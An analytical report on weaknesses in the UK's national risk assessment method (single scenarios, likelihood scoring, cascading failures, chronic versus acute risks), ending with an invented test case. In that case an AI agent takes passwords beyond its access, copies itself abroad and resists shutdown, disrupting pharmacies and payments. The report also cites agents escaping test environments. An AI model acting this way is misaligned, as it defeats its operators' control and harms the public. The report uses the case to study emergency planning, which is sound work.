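Neither Burnham nor Narayan announced plans to add an AI scenario to the NSRA or the NRR. The classified assessment could already include one, since officials can now revise it at any time and the government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the published version.

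## How well the method handles novel and slow-building risks

If officials added an AI scenario to the NSRA, they would assess it with a method that three outside reviews have criticised. The Royal Academy of Engineering submitted its review of the 2019 method in September 2021. A House of Lords select committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that December, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Module 1 report* in July 2024. None of the reviews is mainly about AI, and much of their evidence comes from the pandemic, but most of their objections apply to any risk with little history.

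### One scenario for each risk

Before 2020 the classified assessments had only two scenarios for infectious disease in humans. One was an influenza pandemic. The other was an "emerging infectious disease", which officials expected to stay small. The Inquiry published the number of deaths in each:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
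| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The 2017 public register estimated that an emerging disease could cause up to 100 deaths. The select committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, told the House of Lords (2023) that Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people by January 2023.

The health department based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Its expert advisers said in 2013 that an outbreak of this kind was likely, but that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The figure of 200 deaths was therefore based on much less evidence than a reader of the assessment would have assumed.

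Officials left the effect of countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because it would depend on the virus, but in the emerging disease scenario they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the disease under control. Neither scenario covered a disease other than influenza that contact tracing failed to contain, which is roughly what the UK faced in 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that planners had concentrated on coping with mass illness and had given too little thought to preventing it, for instance through large-scale testing, tracing and isolation.

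In 2016, Exercise Alice simulated a large outbreak of MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. According to the House of Lords committee, the lessons from the exercise included the need for clarity about quarantine and protective equipment. That year's risk assessment still estimated that an emerging disease would cause no more than 1,000 deaths.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach in her evidence to the Inquiry, saying it was unreasonable to expect plans for everything, that the system relied on adapting general capabilities quickly, and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. The Inquiry accepted that governments cannot foresee everything, but it rejected the claim that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan", since SARS and MERS had already shown what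 coronaviruses could do. Hammond's point about capacity is fair for the list as a whole, because three scenarios for each of the current 87 risks would mean writing 261. It is weaker for pandemics, which the government had long ranked as its most serious civil emergency risk.

The Academy recommended a range of scenarios for every risk, and three current or former government chief scientific advisers made similar suggestions to the Lords committee. The government has acted on this for pandemics. The 2022 assessment had a more general pandemic scenario, and officials now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government has moved more slowly on other risks. In January 2025 it "broadly" agreed with the Inquiry's recommendations (UK Government, 2025). A review of the NSRA method now covers the use of multiple scenarios, and the government plans to introduce changes from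 2027 (UK Government, 2026), six years after the Academy's advice.

### Likelihood without a record

The House of Lords committee found that likelihood estimates could be uncertain by at least a factor of ten, particularly for deliberate attacks, where there are few statistics. On the present scale, a risk with a tenfold range of likelihood, such as 0.7% to 7%, could score 2, 3 or 4. The committee concluded that the matrix may mislead readers and give false confidence. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, cautioned ministers and officials against using a risk's position on the matrix to decide how much attention it deserves.

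Even a century of records gives only a rough estimate of how likely a risk is, and AI agents have no comparable record. In 2018 officials told the new health secretary that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Over five years that is a 14% chance, which scores 4. But if pandemics occur at random and at a constant rate, three in a century gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 9 per century. The chance over five years could then be anywhere from about 3% to 35%, and the score could be 3, 4 or 5.

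Critics also object that low likelihood scores push extreme risks down the list. Piers Millett, who gave the Lords evidence on biological risks, said that some very rare events would do so much harm that "we cannot afford to set them aside". The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that impact and preparedness should drive decisions, with less focus on likelihood, and the Inquiry agreed.

Covid-19 is a weaker example of this problem than it first appears. The 2017 register gave both pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases a 4 for likelihood. The emerging disease received less attention because officials expected it to kill few people. They underestimated its impact, as they did with the water supply entry that rose from minor to catastrophic in 2026. Ranking the risks by impact alone would have left the emerging disease well below influenza. The Academy's advice is more useful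 when experts agree that an event would be terrible but disagree about how likely it is. Experts may disagree about both the impact and the likelihood of risks from a new technology.

The Lords committee wanted a second matrix showing vulnerability instead of likelihood. It also wanted officials to group risks using a system devised by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variants of this system. Renn describes each risk with nine indicators, including how long the damage would last and whether it is reversible, then sorts the risks into six classes by how governments need to manage them. In the class called "Cyclops", the impact is high but the likelihood is very uncertain, as with earthquakes. In "Pythia", both are very uncertain, as when people interfere with ecosystems. An AI system that escaped human control would probably belong in Pythia. That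 classification would give a planner more information than a single square on the matrix, because it shows which parts of the assessment are guesswork.

The government kept the matrix of likelihood and impact in 2026, but it had reported in July 2025 that it had begun working with the Academy on a pilot of an alternative. Under the alternative, officials would consider the impact of a broader range of scenarios alongside the country's ability to respond to them.

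Even a poor estimate of likelihood is still useful, because without one every catastrophe that someone can describe has an equal claim on the budget. The list of risks is already under pressure to grow. David Blagden, an academic critic of the British method, suggested to the Lords committee that officials add risks or broaden categories because they do not want to be proved wrong.

### Failures that spread

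The infrastructure researcher Jim Hall told the committee that in tests of the electricity system, 40% of the failures caused other infrastructure to fail as well. He also said that about 15% of homes are at risk of flooding, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is at risk. A flood scenario that counted only flooded homes would therefore miss most of the people who might lose a service.

The response to an emergency can also do harm. A government board on pandemic planning noted in April 2022 that the assessments still did not include a full analysis of measures such as lockdowns, although lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Vallance had warned Hammond in July 2019 that the NSRA did not deal well enough with connections between risks, and Hammond agreed that this needed exploring.

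In 2021 the Academy recommended a cross-government study to map these connections. Its report describes two methods. Specialists can build computer models of the networks, as Hall did, or people from different sectors can meet to work out what would fail next. The second method needs less data and lets participants get to know the people they would have to work with in a crisis. Both are difficult, and one witness told the Lords that no country had solved the problem.

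The Royal Academy of Engineering says officials implemented many of its recommendations in the next assessment, completed in 2022. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry says that assessment did not appear to mention interconnected risks. The Inquiry also found no evidence of progress in a government update from December 2023. Both accounts can be true, because the Academy also made recommendations on several other subjects.

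The Cabinet Office has since developed the Risk and Insight Navigator, a digital version of the NSRA that lets users analyse the links between risks. In July 2025 only Cabinet Office teams could use it, though officials were preparing to extend it to the departments that own the risks. The UK Government also reported that the Cabinet Office had mapped response plans for the knock-on effects of catastrophic risks. This should help a planner see that a cyber attack might lead to a fuel shortage, but it does not produce a likelihood or impact score for the two together.

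### Technology between two processes

The Lords committee complained that the NSRA was too long to be useful and that it neglected chronic risks. Moving chronic risks into a separate analysis partly addresses both complaints, although the public list still grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 89 in 2023. There is also a practical case for the split, because a local resilience forum can rehearse its response to a flood but not to a gradual loss of jobs or of trust in the news, which are matters for the departments that make policy.

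The Inquiry recommended that the government assess long-term risks as well as short-term ones, and consider how they interact. The Chronic Risks Analysis largely meets the recommendation to assess long-term risks. To account for interactions, the government relies on the owners of acute risks to take chronic ones into consideration.

The main objection to the split is that chronic risks are supposed to develop gradually, but some technologies change within months. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, which specialises in data science and AI, told the House of Lords committee that failing to notice how quickly a risk can go from unlikely to likely was "a significant blind spot". They wanted officials to assess the "velocity" of each risk. The Academy similarly recommended timing reviews of each risk according to how sensitive it is to technological and social change, rather than holding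 them at fixed intervals.

The committee proposed assessing risks over five years, with annual updates and more frequent ones for fast-changing risks. It also proposed a fifteen-year assessment for chronic risks, very unlikely risks and risks whose timing is hard to predict. The government has adopted the five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, and its rolling updates can be more frequent than the committee proposed. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers a longer period, but its chapter on AI gives no dates.

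Officials assess AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis, which they don't update continually as they do the NSRA. In the progress report that accompanied the 2026 register, the UK Government still discussed AI under "longer term challenges", mentioning jobs, social trust and deepfakes. Less than two months later, ministers told Parliament about AI agents that had broken out of a test environment.

Some parliamentarians had worried about this kind of gap for years. The astronomer Lord Rees, who sat on the Lords committee, complained that the country was "still in denial" about emerging "mega-threats" (Rees (2023), in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*). The government's scenarios for loss of control of AI are in the science department's AI risk register, which emergency planners do not normally use.

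### An invented example: an AI agent that its operator cannot stop

The following scenario is invented to test the method. A British company uses an AI agent to maintain software for pharmacies and payment firms. While fixing a routine fault, the agent obtains passwords nobody meant it to have and copies itself to servers abroad. It keeps altering the clients' systems after the company tries to shut it down. For ten days, pharmacies in several regions struggle to dispense medicines and many card payments fail, though no person intended any harm.

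This scenario is a discrete event, so it would count as acute in the NSRA, and the harm is considerable. To be included under the 2019 rules, it would also need at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. After the incidents of summer 2026, it would be hard to argue that the chance is lower. But those incidents began in testing or development environments and are little guide to how often an escape would cause disruption on this scale. Officials could therefore accept that the scenario was plausible and still leave it "under review" for lack of evidence.

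They could also leave it out because it resembled another risk. The register already includes "digital resilience failure", which would have many of the same consequences and is probably more likely. Officials used similar reasoning before Covid-19, when they wrongly assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic. The consequences for a pharmacy may be much the same in both cases, but engineers can withdraw a faulty software update, whereas the agent might return through a copy they had missed.

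It would also be hard to decide which department should own the risk. The government gives each risk to the department with day-to-day responsibility for the subject, which here could be the one in charge of AI policy, the health department or the Treasury. The choice matters because the owner writes the scenario, and each department would probably know most about a different part of it. The Inquiry wanted to abolish this system for emergencies that affect the whole country. The UK Government kept it but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in planning for risks with a catastrophic impact score, which is a 5. The Cabinet Office would therefore jointly lead the planning if this risk scored 5, but one department might do most of it if the risk scored 4.

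Since nobody meant any harm, the risk would presumably count as non-malicious, and officials would score it over five years. They chose that period because they can assess accidents and natural hazards confidently over it, but they can hardly do the same for AI agents. They score attacks over two years because the threat can change quickly, and that reason fits AI agents much better. The choice of period could change the score. Suppose the chance is 0.5% this year and doubles every year. The cumulative chance is 1.5% over two years, which scores 3, and 14.7% over five years, which scores 4. An official who assumed the chance would stay at 0.5% a year would get only 2.5% over five years, which scores 3.

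For an attack, analysts assess intent, capability and vulnerability. For AI agents, they could still assess capability and vulnerability by testing what agents can do and how well companies protect their systems. In place of intent, they might use the rate at which agents go beyond their instructions. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if agents carry out a million relevant tasks a day and one task in ten million ends in an escape, there are about 36 escapes a year. If one escape in 1,000 causes serious disruption, the chance of serious disruption over five years is about 17%, which scores 4. If one in 100,000 does, the chance is 0.18%, which scores 1. Evidence is scarcest for the fraction of escapes that cause serious disruption, yet the difference between these two values changes the score by three points.

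The impact score can also fail to separate very different death tolls. A scenario in which missed medicines and delayed treatment led to 1,200 deaths would score 5 for deaths, and so would a version in which nobody regained control for a year and 120,000 people died. Officials might never score the second version, because a reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out highly unlikely variations. Neither the scenario nor the score would then distinguish an agent that engineers stop after ten days from one they cannot stop. Renn's indicators for how lasting and how reversible the damage is would at least draw attention to this difference.

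The method would cope better with the effects on the public. A pharmacy without working computers needs paper records and people without card payments need cash, whatever caused the failure. In 2026 officials reviewed 23 national response capabilities, and a separate team challenged their findings. Officials have also been assessing how well local forums could handle cyber incidents, telecoms failures and other disruption. These preparations would be useful even if nobody had foreseen a runaway agent, provided the responders did not depend on the affected systems.

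They would not stop the agent. To stop it, someone would have to find the copies, cancel the stolen passwords, get help from hosting companies abroad and decide whether to disconnect services that people rely on, which would itself cause disruption, much as lockdown did. The plans for AI agent incidents that ministers announced in October 2026 may cover this work, but a planning assumption about the number of pharmacies out of action would not have prompted anyone to start it. Similarly, planners knew from an assumption of 820,000 deaths to expect overwhelmed hospitals and mortuaries, but it did not lead them to build a system for mass contact tracing.
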